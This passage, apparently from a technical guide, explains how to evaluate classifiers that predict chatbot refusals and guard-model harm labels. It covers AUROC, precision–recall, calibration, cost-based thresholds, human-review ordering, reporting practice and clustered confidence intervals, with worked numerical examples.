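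McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim PR-AUC is better for rare outcomes. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommend precision–recall curves but never say that the area under one should replace AUROC. Readers can use a curve to look up the precision at the recall they need, but they can't get this from the area alone.

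*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the older advice that AUROC is potentially deceptive for rare outcomes and that precision–recall curves are often more informative. With 20 refusals in the test set, moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top raises AUROC by 0.05, however many answered prompts there are. *VAE-Inf* (2026) is therefore wrong, as a general statement, that abundant negative cases may dominate AUROC so that even a large improvement on the rare class may hardly change it. AUROC is insensitive to improvement among prompts that already rank high. Raising a refused prompt's score so that it exceeds 99.9% of the answered prompts instead of 97.5% adds almost nothing to AUROC, but when refusals are rare it can mean far fewer false alarms.

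Work on medical prediction has moved towards the critics' position. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that PR-AUC is lower than AUROC for rare events because the two measure different things, and objects that precision and recall ignore true negatives. For refusals, true negatives are the prompts that the classifier correctly predicts the model will answer, and they make up most of a chatbot's traffic. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers software that looks for early cancer in images of the oesophagus, does not favour either area under the curve in general and points out that neither shows the burden of false alarms.

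Choosing between AUROC and PR-AUC can change conclusions in practice. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared methods that guess missing connections in networks. With ten negative cases for every positive one, the two metrics often ranked the methods quite differently. The paper recommends PR-AUC, or the precision among the top-ranked cases, on test sets with a realistic imbalance. That advice suits link prediction, where users look mainly at the top of the list, but the disagreement between the metrics doesn't show which ranking is right.

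### Partial areas

A partial AUROC covers only the part of the ROC curve that someone might use, such as false-positive rates up to 0.1. In the example, this range contains the 79 highest-scoring of the 790 answered prompts, and the area over it is 0.0436. Dividing by the width of the range, 0.1, gives an average recall of 0.44. To make the result look like an ordinary AUROC, the McClish correction rescales it so that random scores get 0.5 and perfect scores get 1. For a range from 0 to c and an area A,

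scaled area = ½ × (1 + (A − c²/2) / (c − c²/2))

which gives 0.70 here. This is lower than the full AUROC of 0.856, but the two numbers are on different scales, so the comparison says nothing about where the classifier is weak.

Richardson and colleagues recommend the partial area under the ROC curve when the highest-scored cases matter most. It distinguished the two simulated classifiers that AUROC could not, and it did not change with the base rate. In a test of predicting which parts of an antibody bind to its target, a modern model beat a simple one by only 0.02 in AUROC but by 0.07 in partial area.

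But their limit of 0.1 is too generous for very rare outcomes. They imagine a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies. Even if all 100 choices were wrong, the false-positive rate would be about 0.001, so 99% of the range up to 0.1 is irrelevant to this researcher. If 2% of cases are refusals, a classifier that found every refusal at a false-positive rate of 0.1 would have a precision of only 0.17. A sensible limit is the number of false alarms that someone can handle divided by the expected number of negative cases.

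### Recall at a fixed false-refusal rate

When a guard model's score decides which requests to refuse, the false-positive rate, or false-refusal rate, is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it refuses. An operator who knows the highest false-refusal rate it can accept, such as 1%, can report recall at that limit instead of the area under the curve.

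*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) defines this as the highest recall among all thresholds whose false-positive rate is no more than a limit u. In the 1,000-prompt example, where false positives are answered prompts, only the threshold of 0.9 meets a limit of 5%, and its recall is 0.38. The next threshold, 0.7, has a false-positive rate of 8.9%. A program that draws a straight line between the two points gives a recall of 0.47 at exactly 5%. The classifier can reach that recall only by flagging a random 39% of the prompts that score 0.7, and few operators would want to refuse requests at random.

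The paper rejects AUROC for its purpose because even a small false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when positives are rare. It instead maximises recall subject to a limit on the share of flagged cases that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision. Limiting this share can give very different results from limiting the false-positive rate. If the operator requires at least half of the flagged prompts to be refusals, the example achieves a recall of 0.76 when 21% of prompts are refusals. When only 2% are refusals, no threshold meets the requirement, although recall at a false-positive rate of 5% is still 0.38.

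A limit on the false-refusal rate protects people who send harmless requests, because it caps their chance of a wrongful refusal regardless of what others send, while a minimum precision protects the reviewers who read what the system flags. Either way, the team should report both the recall and the false-positive rate on the test set, because a threshold chosen on other prompts will rarely meet the limit exactly, especially when the limit is strict. In the example, a 1% limit allows false positives on only 7 of the 790 answered prompts, and that count can easily vary by a few through chance.

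## Why the measures disagree, and which to trust for which decision

The classifier in the 1,000-prompt example has an AUROC of 0.856, an average precision of 0.610, a Brier score of 0.122 and an ECE of 0.11. A reader could call it good, mediocre or poor depending on which of these numbers they see. The measures depend on different factors, some of which have nothing to do with the classifier. When choosing a measure, it helps to know which factors affect it and whether they matter for the decision.

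### What moves each measure

The table below shows the example recomputed after four changes, each made separately. Recalibration replaces each score with its bin's refusal rate. For the lower base rate, 2% of prompts end in refusal, but the distribution of scores within each group, refused and answered, stays the same. For judge error, the guard model that Yang and colleagues tested labels the replies, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 88%. For easier prompts, the team adds 1,000 benign prompts that the classifier scores 0.01 and the chat model never refuses.

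| Measure | Original | Recalibrated | 2% refusals | Judge error | Easy prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.11 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Brier score | 0.122 | 0.107 | 0.101 | 0.181 | 0.061 |
| Brier skill | 0.26 | 0.36 | −4.2 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| AUROC | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.715 | 0.936 |
| Average precision | 0.610 | 0.610 | 0.139 | 0.486 | 0.610 |
| Spearman across bins | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

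Only Spearman's correlation is the same in every column. That is not a reason to prefer it, because it is also 1.0 when refusal rates rise only from 0.200 to 0.220.

At a base rate of 2%, the Brier score improves (falls) because the classifier's squared errors are smaller on answered prompts, which now make up nearly all prompts. But skill drops sharply. The classifier predicts 245 refusals per 1,000 prompts when only 20 occur, so a constant forecast of 0.02 would do far better.

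Judge error barely changes ECE, but this is a coincidence. The judge's false alarms raise the apparent refusal rate in the lower bins, and its missed refusals reduce the rate in the upper bins, but the weighted average of the calibration gaps stays nearly the same. AUROC falls more because the judge labels 95 answered prompts as refusals, most of which have low scores.

The phrase rule from the same study misses most refusals but never mislabels an answer. With its labels, ECE more than doubles to 0.24, while AUROC falls only to 0.80. Missing refusals therefore worsens measured calibration more than measured discrimination, while mislabeling answers as refusals does the reverse.

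### Easy prompts and constant forecasts

The 1,000 easy prompts don't change how the classifier treats any of the original ones. They add 210 × 1,000 pairs of a refused and an answered prompt, and the refused prompt has the higher score in every one. AUROC becomes

(141,950 + 210,000) / (210 × 1,790) = 0.936

The Brier score halves because the new prompts double the number of prompts but add almost nothing to the sum of squared errors. ECE becomes the average of 0.11 for the old prompts and 0.01 for the new ones. Recall at a false-positive rate of at most 5% rises from 0.38 to 0.62 because a threshold of 0.7 now flags only 70 of 1,790 answered prompts.

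Average precision stays at 0.610 because all the new prompts rank below every refusal. But if the team instead added 1,000 blatantly harmful prompts that the classifier scores 0.99 and the model always refuses, average precision would rise to 0.98 and AUROC to 0.97. Many refusal test sets contain such prompts. For example, a sixth of the requests that Gondil used came from AdvBench, a public collection of clearly harmful instructions.

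Both AUROCs, 0.856 and 0.936, are valid. The higher one may better describe everyday use, because ordinary chatbot traffic consists mostly of easy prompts, while the lower one is more informative about prompts whose outcome is in doubt. If one team reported 0.936 and another 0.856, it would be a mistake to credit the classifier, since the gap could come from the mix of prompts. Calculating AUROC separately for obviously benign, borderline and obviously harmful prompts shows how much it varies with the type of prompt.

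A forecast can be perfectly calibrated on a set of prompts without discriminating between them at all. If the team predicts 0.21 for every prompt in the example, the ECE is 0, better than the classifier's, but the AUROC is 0.5. This perfect calibration depends on the mix of prompts. Adding the 1,000 easy prompts lowers the refusal rate to 10.5% and raises the constant forecast's ECE to 0.105, worse than the classifier's 0.06.

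### The limit set by random refusals

An AUROC of 0.856 might mean that the classifier doesn't use some relevant information in the prompts. It might also be the highest score any classifier could reach, because a chat model often gives different replies to the same prompt.

Suppose every prompt scored 0.9 has a true refusal probability of 0.8, every prompt scored 0.7 has a probability of 0.5, and so on down the table of observed rates. Take one prompt with a probability of 0.8 and one with 0.5. The model refuses only the first with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and only the second with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Ranking the first prompt higher is therefore right in 80% of the cases where the outcomes differ, and no other ranking does better. For any two probabilities q₁ and q₂,

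q₁(1 − q₂) > q₂(1 − q₁) exactly when q₁ > q₂

so the best order is always the order of the true probabilities. Within a bin all the probabilities are equal, and any ranking is a coin toss. The classifier already has the bins in the right order, so no score can beat an AUROC of 0.856 on average. The Brier score has a limit too, the average of q(1 − q), which is 0.1067 here. A score can beat either limit on one test set by luck, particularly if the team tries many scores and keeps the best.

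The same table of refusals could also come from a model that always makes the same decision on a given prompt, and a better classifier could then reach an AUROC of 1 and a Brier score of 0. To tell the two cases apart, send every prompt twice. About 21% of prompts will get one refusal and one answer if the model's decisions vary between attempts, and none will if they are fixed.

With more runs per prompt, the team can estimate the limit directly. It scores each prompt by its refusal rate in half the runs, then calculates the AUROC of those scores on the other half. This estimate will be slightly too low, because a rate from a few runs only roughly approximates the true probability of refusal. A classifier with an AUROC close to this estimate has little room to improve.

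Judge errors also limit the measured AUROC. With the guard model's labels, even a score that matched every true outcome would have an AUROC of only about 0.80.

### Four models forecasting their own refusals

Gondil's study of models that predict their own refusals contains examples of most of these problems. The last column of the table follows from his figures for accuracy and for the share of forecasts given the top confidence rating (5 out of 5).

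| Model | d′ | Criterion | ECE | Accuracy | Accuracy at top confidence | Accuracy below top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.048 | 93.0% | 96.4% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 0.216 | 80.0% | 76.3% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 0.017 | 95.7% | 98.3% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 0.095 | 88.9% | 89.8% | 83% |

The discrimination statistic d′ can be converted to an AUROC with an extra assumption. Suppose each model has an internal sense of how likely it is to refuse, which follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 for answered requests and the same curve shifted up by d′ for refused ones. The difference between a random refused request and a random answered one then has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The probability that it is positive is

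AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.99 for Llama and 0.96 for GPT-5.2. So Llama seems to discriminate better, although its ECE is more than twice as high and its forecasts are wrong almost twice as often.

The criterion explains much of the contrast. It is the negative of the average of the two normal scores used in d′, one for the share of refusals correctly forecast and one for the share of answers wrongly forecast as refusals. A negative criterion means the model leans towards forecasting refusal. If Llama had no such lean, its d′ of 3.29 would imply an accuracy of about 95%, against 88% for GPT-5.2. A poor threshold is much easier to fix than poor discrimination.

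Llama's lead over GPT-5.2 is uncertain, however. A yes-or-no forecast gives only one point on the ROC curve, and the rest of the curve depends on the normal assumption. Joining that point to the corners with straight lines gives areas under the curve of 0.89 for Llama and 0.88 for GPT-5.2. Llama's figures are also inconsistent. Its d′ and criterion imply that it wrongly forecast refusal for 22% of the requests it answered, but its forecasts were wrong for 31% of the requests it refused rarely or never. With a rate of 31%, its d′ would be closer to 3.0, and its straight-line area would fall below GPT-5.2's.

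Llama was right 76% of the time when it was most confident and 94% of the time otherwise, so a team that sent Llama's least confident forecasts to a human would be checking the more accurate ones. Routing by confidence requires that more confident forecasts be right more often. Gondil concludes that it requires good calibration, but lowering all of Llama's confidence ratings could bring their average into line with its accuracy, and reviewers would still get the wrong cases.

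He also reports that d′ falls by 40% to 75% at the "boundary", among requests that a model refused 20–40% or 60–80% of the time. Much of this drop comes from the grouping. Most requests had three versions, so those in the 20–40% group had one refusal and two answers. If a model makes the same forecast for all three versions, it forecasts refusal equally often for the refused and the answered ones, so its d′ is zero however good its self-knowledge, and its accuracy can't exceed 67%. GPT-5.2 was 66% accurate in that group. The two Claude models were 75% and 78% accurate, so their forecasts evidently changed with the wording.

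The three versions also explain most of the gap that Gondil found between refusal rates of 40% and 60%. A request with a true refusal probability of 0.5 would produce one or two refusals 75% of the time, and none or three otherwise. GPT-5.2 had 75 requests in the boundary groups, as many as 100 such requests among the 300 would produce on average. The data are therefore compatible with a great deal of randomness and can't support the claim that truly ambiguous requests are rare.

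### Low calibration error with many misses

The largest comparison of this kind concerns harm labels, not refusals. Hu's *Safety-Flag* combines seven public safety benchmarks into a single task in which a model flags an item as unsafe or lets it through. Each benchmark contributes about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. Confidence is the probability the model gives its chosen option. The last two columns show the error rate on all items and on the half where the model was most confident.

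| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 21% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 26% | 12% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 32% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 14% | 4% |

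Hu ranks five models, leaving out Qwen2.5 32B because its runs mixed numerical precisions. OLMo has the lowest ECE of the five but misses 54% of harmful items. ECE can't show this because it pools both kinds of error. When Hu calculated ECE separately for each class, OLMo's was 0.31 on harmful items and 0.06 on benign ones. OLMo's confidence also poorly predicts its mistakes. Keeping only the most confident half of its decisions lowers its error rate by less than a quarter, while doing the same for Mistral lowers the error rate by more than half, even though Mistral's ECE is much higher.

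Hu then recalibrated each model by temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of its verdict by a single number T. All the models were overconfident, with fitted values of T between 2.7 and 9.0. At Llama's value of 9.0, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.62. Over 20 random splits into fitting and test halves, ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. Dividing the log odds by these values moves probabilities towards 0.5 without moving any across it or changing their order, so every verdict and the ranking of items by confidence stayed the same.

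For the same reason, one temperature cannot correct a lean towards flagging. After temperature scaling, Llama still flags 85% of benign items and has an ECE of 0.118. Logistic recalibration could change its verdicts because it adds a constant to the log odds as well as rescaling them. An operator could also raise Llama's threshold, accepting more misses in return for fewer false alarms. Hu's claim that the choice of model sets the balance between false alarms and misses therefore holds only while the threshold stays at 0.5.

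Even the direction of a model's errors may be less stable than it appears in the table. In the standard prompt, option A flags the item and option B lets it through. When Hu swapped the letters on a benchmark of everyday moral judgments, OLMo's false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%, while Llama's false alarm rate fell from 100% to 42%.

Balancing the classes is a sensible way to expose models that flag everything, but it makes the recalibrated probabilities correct only where half of all items are harmful. Where 1% are harmful, you have to multiply the odds by 1/99, which turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.08.

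### The cost of doing nothing

To show how the best model depends on the circumstances, Hu calculates an expected cost per item. Let π be the share of harmful items and λ the cost of a miss when a false alarm costs 1:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Hu applies this to 15 combinations of π and λ. OLMo is the cheapest of the six models in five of them, Gemma in one and Qwen2.5 32B in the other nine. But the comparison leaves out two policies that need no model at all. Flagging nothing costs π × λ, and flagging everything costs 1 − π. Adding them changes the answer in six of the 15 cases:

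| Harmful share | Cost of a miss | Cheapest model | Its cost | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | OLMo 2 7B | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 5% | 1 | OLMo 2 7B | 0.120 | 0.050 | 0.950 |
| 10% | 1 | OLMo 2 7B | 0.142 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 1% | 5 | OLMo 2 7B | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.990 |
| 1% | 10 | OLMo 2 7B | 0.151 | 0.100 | 0.990 |
| 50% | 10 | Gemma 2 9B | 0.511 | 5.000 | 0.500 |

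Hu's advice to prefer OLMo when harmful content is rare therefore fails whenever the calculation selects OLMo. If 1% of items are harmful and both kinds of error count equally, OLMo makes ten times as many errors as no moderation.

OLMo's verdicts would not be the best choice for any other π and λ either. An operator could apply Qwen2.5 32B to a random 53% of items and let the rest through. That policy would match OLMo's false-alarm rate of 9.8% and catch 48% of harmful items, compared with OLMo's 46%. With about 700 harmful items, the two-point margin could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of an advantage for OLMo.

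Guard models do better where harm is rare, because they raise fewer false alarms. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of benign items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones. If 1% of items were harmful and a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm, its weighted error would be 0.082, compared with 0.100 for flagging nothing. Hu tested the guards on only six of the seven benchmarks, so the guards' figures aren't fully comparable with those in the table.

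These costs use a threshold of 0.5 for every model. A fairer comparison would recalibrate each model, adjust it for the expected share of harmful items and set its threshold from the relative costs of wrongly refusing and wrongly complying.

### Setting a threshold

An operator who acts on a score needs it to be calibrated well enough to put prompts on the correct side of the threshold, and AUROC can't show whether it is. Suppose an operator wants to send a prompt to a human when the chat model is likely to refuse it, and a missed refusal is 1.5 times as bad as a needless referral. The right threshold is a refusal probability of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4.

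With the original scores, the operator refers the 300 prompts that score 0.5 or more. The model would have answered 140 of these, and the operator misses 50 refusals, so the weighted error count is 140 + 1.5 × 50 = 215. After recalibration, the prompts that scored 0.5 have a predicted risk of 0.30 and fall below the threshold. The operator then refers 200 prompts, 70 of them needlessly, and misses 80 refusals, so the count falls to 70 + 1.5 × 80 = 190. AUROC is 0.856 in both cases.

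*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* recommends a measure called net benefit for such decisions. With N prompts and a threshold t,

net benefit = flagged refusals/N − (flagged answers/N) × t/(1 − t)

In the example, net benefit is 0.067 before recalibration and 0.083 after. Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero, so a negative value means the classifier leads to worse decisions than flagging nothing. Net benefit rescales Hu's cost formula and adds the baseline that formula lacks. If the operator can't name an exact cost ratio, the paper suggests plotting net benefit over the range of thresholds people consider reasonable.

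Judging recalibration by accuracy or F1 can lead a team to reject a real improvement. The paper illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as unnecessary advanced surgery. On 894 new patients, the model's probabilities were too low. Recalibration improved the probabilities and sensitivity, but accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold became markedly worse. More patients exceeded the threshold, which produced more false alarms, and accuracy counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed cancer.

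### Ordering cases for human review

If reviewers want to read the prompts that the model is most likely to refuse, the right measure is precision at the number of prompts they have time to read. If they want to catch the classifier's mistakes, the forecasts should be ranked by confidence, and a risk–coverage curve shows how good that ranking is. The curve plots risk against coverage, where coverage is the share of forecasts handled automatically, starting with the most confident, and risk is the error rate within that share. Better models have a lower area under the curve (AURC).

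Suppose the classifier in the example forecasts "refuse" for prompts scored 0.7 or 0.9 and "answer" for the rest:

| Score | Forecast | Prompts | Wrong forecasts | Confidence before recalibration | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Answer | 500 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | Answer | 200 | 30 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | Answer | 100 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | Refuse | 100 | 50 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
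| 0.9 | Refuse | 100 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

The forecasts are wrong for 150 of the 1,000 prompts, and the reviewers can check 200. If they check the prompts with the lowest original confidence, they get the 100 scored 0.5 and a random 100 of the 300 scored 0.7. They catch about 57 mistakes, and 11.7% of the remaining 800 forecasts are wrong. If they use the recalibrated confidence instead, they check the prompts scored 0.5 and 0.7 and catch 80 mistakes, and 8.8% of the remaining forecasts are wrong.

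Recalibration improved the review order without changing the order of the refusal scores, and so without changing AUROC. This is possible because confidence measures how certain a forecast is, whether the forecast is "refuse" or "answer". The original classifier overpredicts refusal, so its "refuse" forecasts are too confident and its "answer" forecasts are not confident enough. Temperature scaling could not have fixed this because it treats both kinds of forecast the same way. Tae and Lee address the same problem in search systems with a separate curve for each predicted label. Their method improved AURC on most of their data without changing accuracy or ECE.

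Recalibration that only rescales confidence does little for review. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measured how far real curves fall short of a perfect ordering, in which every wrong forecast comes last. For all three image classifiers they tested, each a different size, temperature scaling improved ECE but barely narrowed the shortfall. Averaging five separately trained copies of a classifier narrowed it most. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can reorder some cases, which may explain the small gains other researchers have found. Rabanser and Papernot also advise against recalibrating by bins before a review, because all cases in a bin then tie and the choice among them is random.

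The paper's theorem breaks the shortfall down into several sources, but the breakdown is less informative than it looks. For two classes, the term for the model's own limitations is the gap between the chance that the model's prediction is right and the chance of a "yes". That gap is close to its maximum when the model correctly and confidently predicts "no". The bound therefore holds but can be very loose, so the experiments are better evidence.

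Perfect ordering is also an unfair standard when refusals are partly random. In the example, a perfect order would put all 150 mistakes among the 200 reviewed prompts, leaving none among the other 800. But if all prompts in a bin share one refusal probability, the recalibrated order is already the best possible, and the entire 8.8% is due to chance. Rabanser and Papernot found the same effect in simulations, where noisier labels consistently lowered accuracy at a given coverage.

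### Forecasting the number of refusals

A provider may want to know how many refusals to expect next month, for example to staff an appeals team. The forecast is the sum of the predicted probabilities, so its accuracy depends on calibration on average. The classifier in the example forecasts 320 refusals per 1,000 prompts when 210 occur, while the constant forecast gives exactly 210. The ratio of observed to expected refusals summarises the error, and for the classifier it is 210/320 = 0.66. ADNEX has an AUROC of 0.91, yet it predicted too few malignant tumours, with a ratio of 1.23.

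Discrimination becomes useful once the mix of prompts changes. For example, if 90% of next month's prompts score 0.1, the refusal rate falls to 7.4%, as in the earlier reweighting.

| Forecast | Refusals per 1,000, original mix | Refusals per 1,000, new mix |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.21 | 210 | 210 |
| Original classifier | 320 | 144 |
| Recalibrated classifier | 210 | 74 |
| Actual | 210 | 74 |

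The constant forecast is now almost three times too high, while the recalibrated classifier follows the change. So a ratio of 1 on last month's data is not enough. The forecast needs to be right in each bin, and preferably for each major topic, because errors that cancel in one mix won't cancel in another.

### Choosing between classifiers

When the team has no particular decision in mind, a strictly proper score such as the Brier score or log loss is the best basis for choosing between classifiers, because it reflects both discrimination and calibration. Both classifiers must be scored on the same prompts. If the team has enough data to recalibrate them, it should do so and then compare their scores on fresh prompts. Otherwise it might reject a classifier that needs only recalibration, like the one whose predictions are all 0.45 or 0.55. When the costs are known, the team should choose by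 expected cost or net benefit at the relevant threshold.

Choosing a guard model by ranking alone can miss poor calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* tested 13 guards on the same data. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, Qwen3Guard 8B and Llama Guard 3 ranked harmful prompts about equally well (PR-AUCs of 0.862 and 0.873), but Qwen3Guard was much worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.269, against 0.071). The difference matters to anyone who uses the guards as supplied, because at a threshold of 0.5 Qwen3Guard's F1 was 68%, against 79% for Llama Guard 3. The tests ran Qwen3Guard in its "strict" mode, which may have contributed to its poor calibration.

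The paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well it can reconstruct a text when the text is assumed to be safe and when it is assumed to be unsafe. It has the lowest average ECE of the 13 guards, at 0.088. Qwen3Guard 8B has the highest average PR-AUC, at 0.941, but an ECE of 0.138. The ECE average includes a set of entirely harmless prompts, which the PR-AUC average omits because PR-AUC is undefined there. Without that set, LLaDA-Guard still has the lower ECE, at 0.077 compared with 0.122. Its PR-AUC is 0.927, and more than half of the gap to Qwen3Guard comes from one benchmark, ToxicChat.

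A team with a few thousand labelled prompts from its own traffic could reasonably start with Qwen3Guard and recalibrate it, especially if that traffic resembles ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages to a chatbot. LLaDA-Guard would probably be better for a team that can't recalibrate the scores.

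## Writing up the results

The classifier in the 1,000-prompt example has an AUROC of 0.86 on the team's prompts and 0.94 once the team adds easy ones, so readers can't interpret either figure without knowing which prompts it came from. A report should describe the test, in roughly the order the team made its decisions, before it gives any measures.

### What readers need to know about the test

The report should begin by stating what the score predicts, such as a harm label or refusal by a particular chat model, and whether the system also uses the score to decide which requests to refuse. It should then define a refusal, give the rule for partial answers, and identify the judge, with its sensitivity and specificity.

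The judge's errors belong next to the results because ordinary intervals leave them out. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* gives intervals that account for the sampling of prompts, and for benign prompts these extend less than one percentage point either side of the refusal rate. But on a balanced set of replies that people also labelled, the automatic judge found refusal rates of 16.7% for benign prompts and 82.0% for harmful ones, while the human labels gave 23.3% and 76.7%. The judge made the models look better by more than five points on each kind of prompt.

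The report should then name the exact model version, the system prompt, the temperature, the maximum reply length, the number of samples per prompt, and any filter in front of the model, because a result applies to one version of the whole system. In the Arabic study, adding Llama Guard 3 to the model Fanar lowered the refusal rate on benign prompts from 28.8% to 5.4%, but after further fine-tuning of Fanar, the same guard raised the rate from 14.0% to 22.0%. A filter that only blocks requests can't lower a refusal rate, so readers also need to know exactly how the guard and the model work together.

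Readers need the prompts' source, dates, languages, selection method and any weights. The Arabic study reports that its records lack the exact version of GPT-4o mini that rewrote some prompts and the program that added spelling noise to others, so nobody can rebuild those prompts exactly. Next, readers need the base rate in the test set and, if the team can estimate it, in real traffic.

The summary measures and the error rates at the threshold in use follow the reliability diagram, with its counts and Wilson intervals. The error rates are needed alongside AUROC because models with nearly the same AUROC can have very different error rates. The Arabic study also scored prompts by an internal refusal signal and chose a threshold for each model. The score separated harmful from benign prompts about equally well for ALLaM and Qwen2.5 7B, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.955. But at the chosen thresholds,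 it flagged 95.0% of harmful prompts and 27.5% of benign ones for ALLaM, compared with 83.3% and 6.4% for Qwen.

If readers will use different thresholds, the report can add a Murphy curve, which Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend alongside the reliability diagram and the ROC curve. The curve's height shows the loss from wrong decisions at each threshold, and the area under it is the Brier score. In their comparison of solar flare forecasts, one forecast was better than another at thresholds up to about 0.30 and worse above 0.50, so the right choice depended on the user's threshold.

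### Intervals for prompts that come in families

Many test sets contain several paraphrases of each request. Suppose a team writes 300 requests in three versions each and collects 900 responses. If the model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so the 900 responses carry less information than responses to 900 unrelated requests would.

Let each outcome have variance σ², let two versions of the same request have correlation ρ, and let m be the number of versions. The sum of the m outcomes has a variance of mσ² from the outcomes themselves and m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing this by mσ², the variance for unrelated prompts, gives the design effect:

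design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With three versions of each request and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the 900 responses contain as much information as 900/2.6 = 346 independent ones. The two extra versions of each request add 600 responses but only as much information as 46 new requests would. At a refusal rate of 21%, the 95% interval extends 4.3 percentage points either side, compared with 2.7 if the team treats all 900 responses as independent.

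Even with a correlation ρ of 0.8, two versions with refusal rate π have different outcomes with probability 2π(1 − π)(1 − ρ), which is about 7% here. The team can also solve this formula for ρ to estimate it from the share of pairs that disagree.

Clustering can have a much larger effect than this. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 2,400 answers to 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was only 0.258, but with 20 answers per prompt the design effect was 5.90, which left an effective sample of 407. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions per underlying rule, the correlation within a rule was near 0.9. This reduced several thousand questions to an effective sample of about 130 and widened the interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition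 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

A small effective sample is a particular problem when a test finds no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful reply are enough to rule out a 1% harm rate with a 5% chance of error, and notes that AdvBench exceeds this with 520 prompts. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent. If 520 prompts came in families with a design effect of 2.6, they would be equivalent to about 200 independent prompts, fewer than the 299 required.

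A bootstrap by family gives intervals for nearly every measure at once. The team draws 300 requests at random from its 300, with replacement, and keeps all three versions of each request it draws. It calculates the measures on this new set, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results for each measure as the interval. Resampling single responses would treat paraphrases as unrelated and make the intervals too narrow. Resampling also adds noise that pushes ECE upwards, so the report should also give the ECE that a perfectly calibrated score would have on the same prompts.

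Some versions of the bootstrap also resample within each family. In simulations, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that this works better when each cluster contains a moderate number of texts but makes intervals too wide when it contains only a few. With three paraphrases per family, it is better to keep families whole. Anglin also found that the ordinary percentile bootstrap is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. For a rate such as 95% recall, a Wilson interval based on the effective sample size is safer. Recall is computed only on the refused prompts, which may be few even in a large test.

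No method works well with very few families. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, using 20 items with 84 replies each. For one effect on harmful replies, the standard test gave a p-value of 0.025 and a bootstrap by item gave 0.18. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result because a few unstable resamples inflated the bootstrap figure. That instability is a reason to collect more items rather than to prefer the smaller p-value.

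### Comparing two classifiers or two models

When two classifiers score the same prompts, the team should calculate the difference for each prompt and find the standard error of those differences. With d_i as the difference on prompt i and d̄ as the average,

standard error = √(sum of (d_i − d̄)² / (n × (n − 1)))

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) takes this formula from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

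Suppose the team fits a second classifier on other data, and it predicts 0.04, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80 where the first predicts 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. On the 1,000 prompts, its Brier score is 0.107, compared with 0.122 for the first. If the team treats the two scores as coming from separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.033, so there might be no improvement. The paired interval, from 0.009 to 0.022, excludes zero. Most of the variation comes from prompts that are hard for both classifiers, and pairing removes it. Unpaired samples would need to be more than seven times as large to give the same precision.

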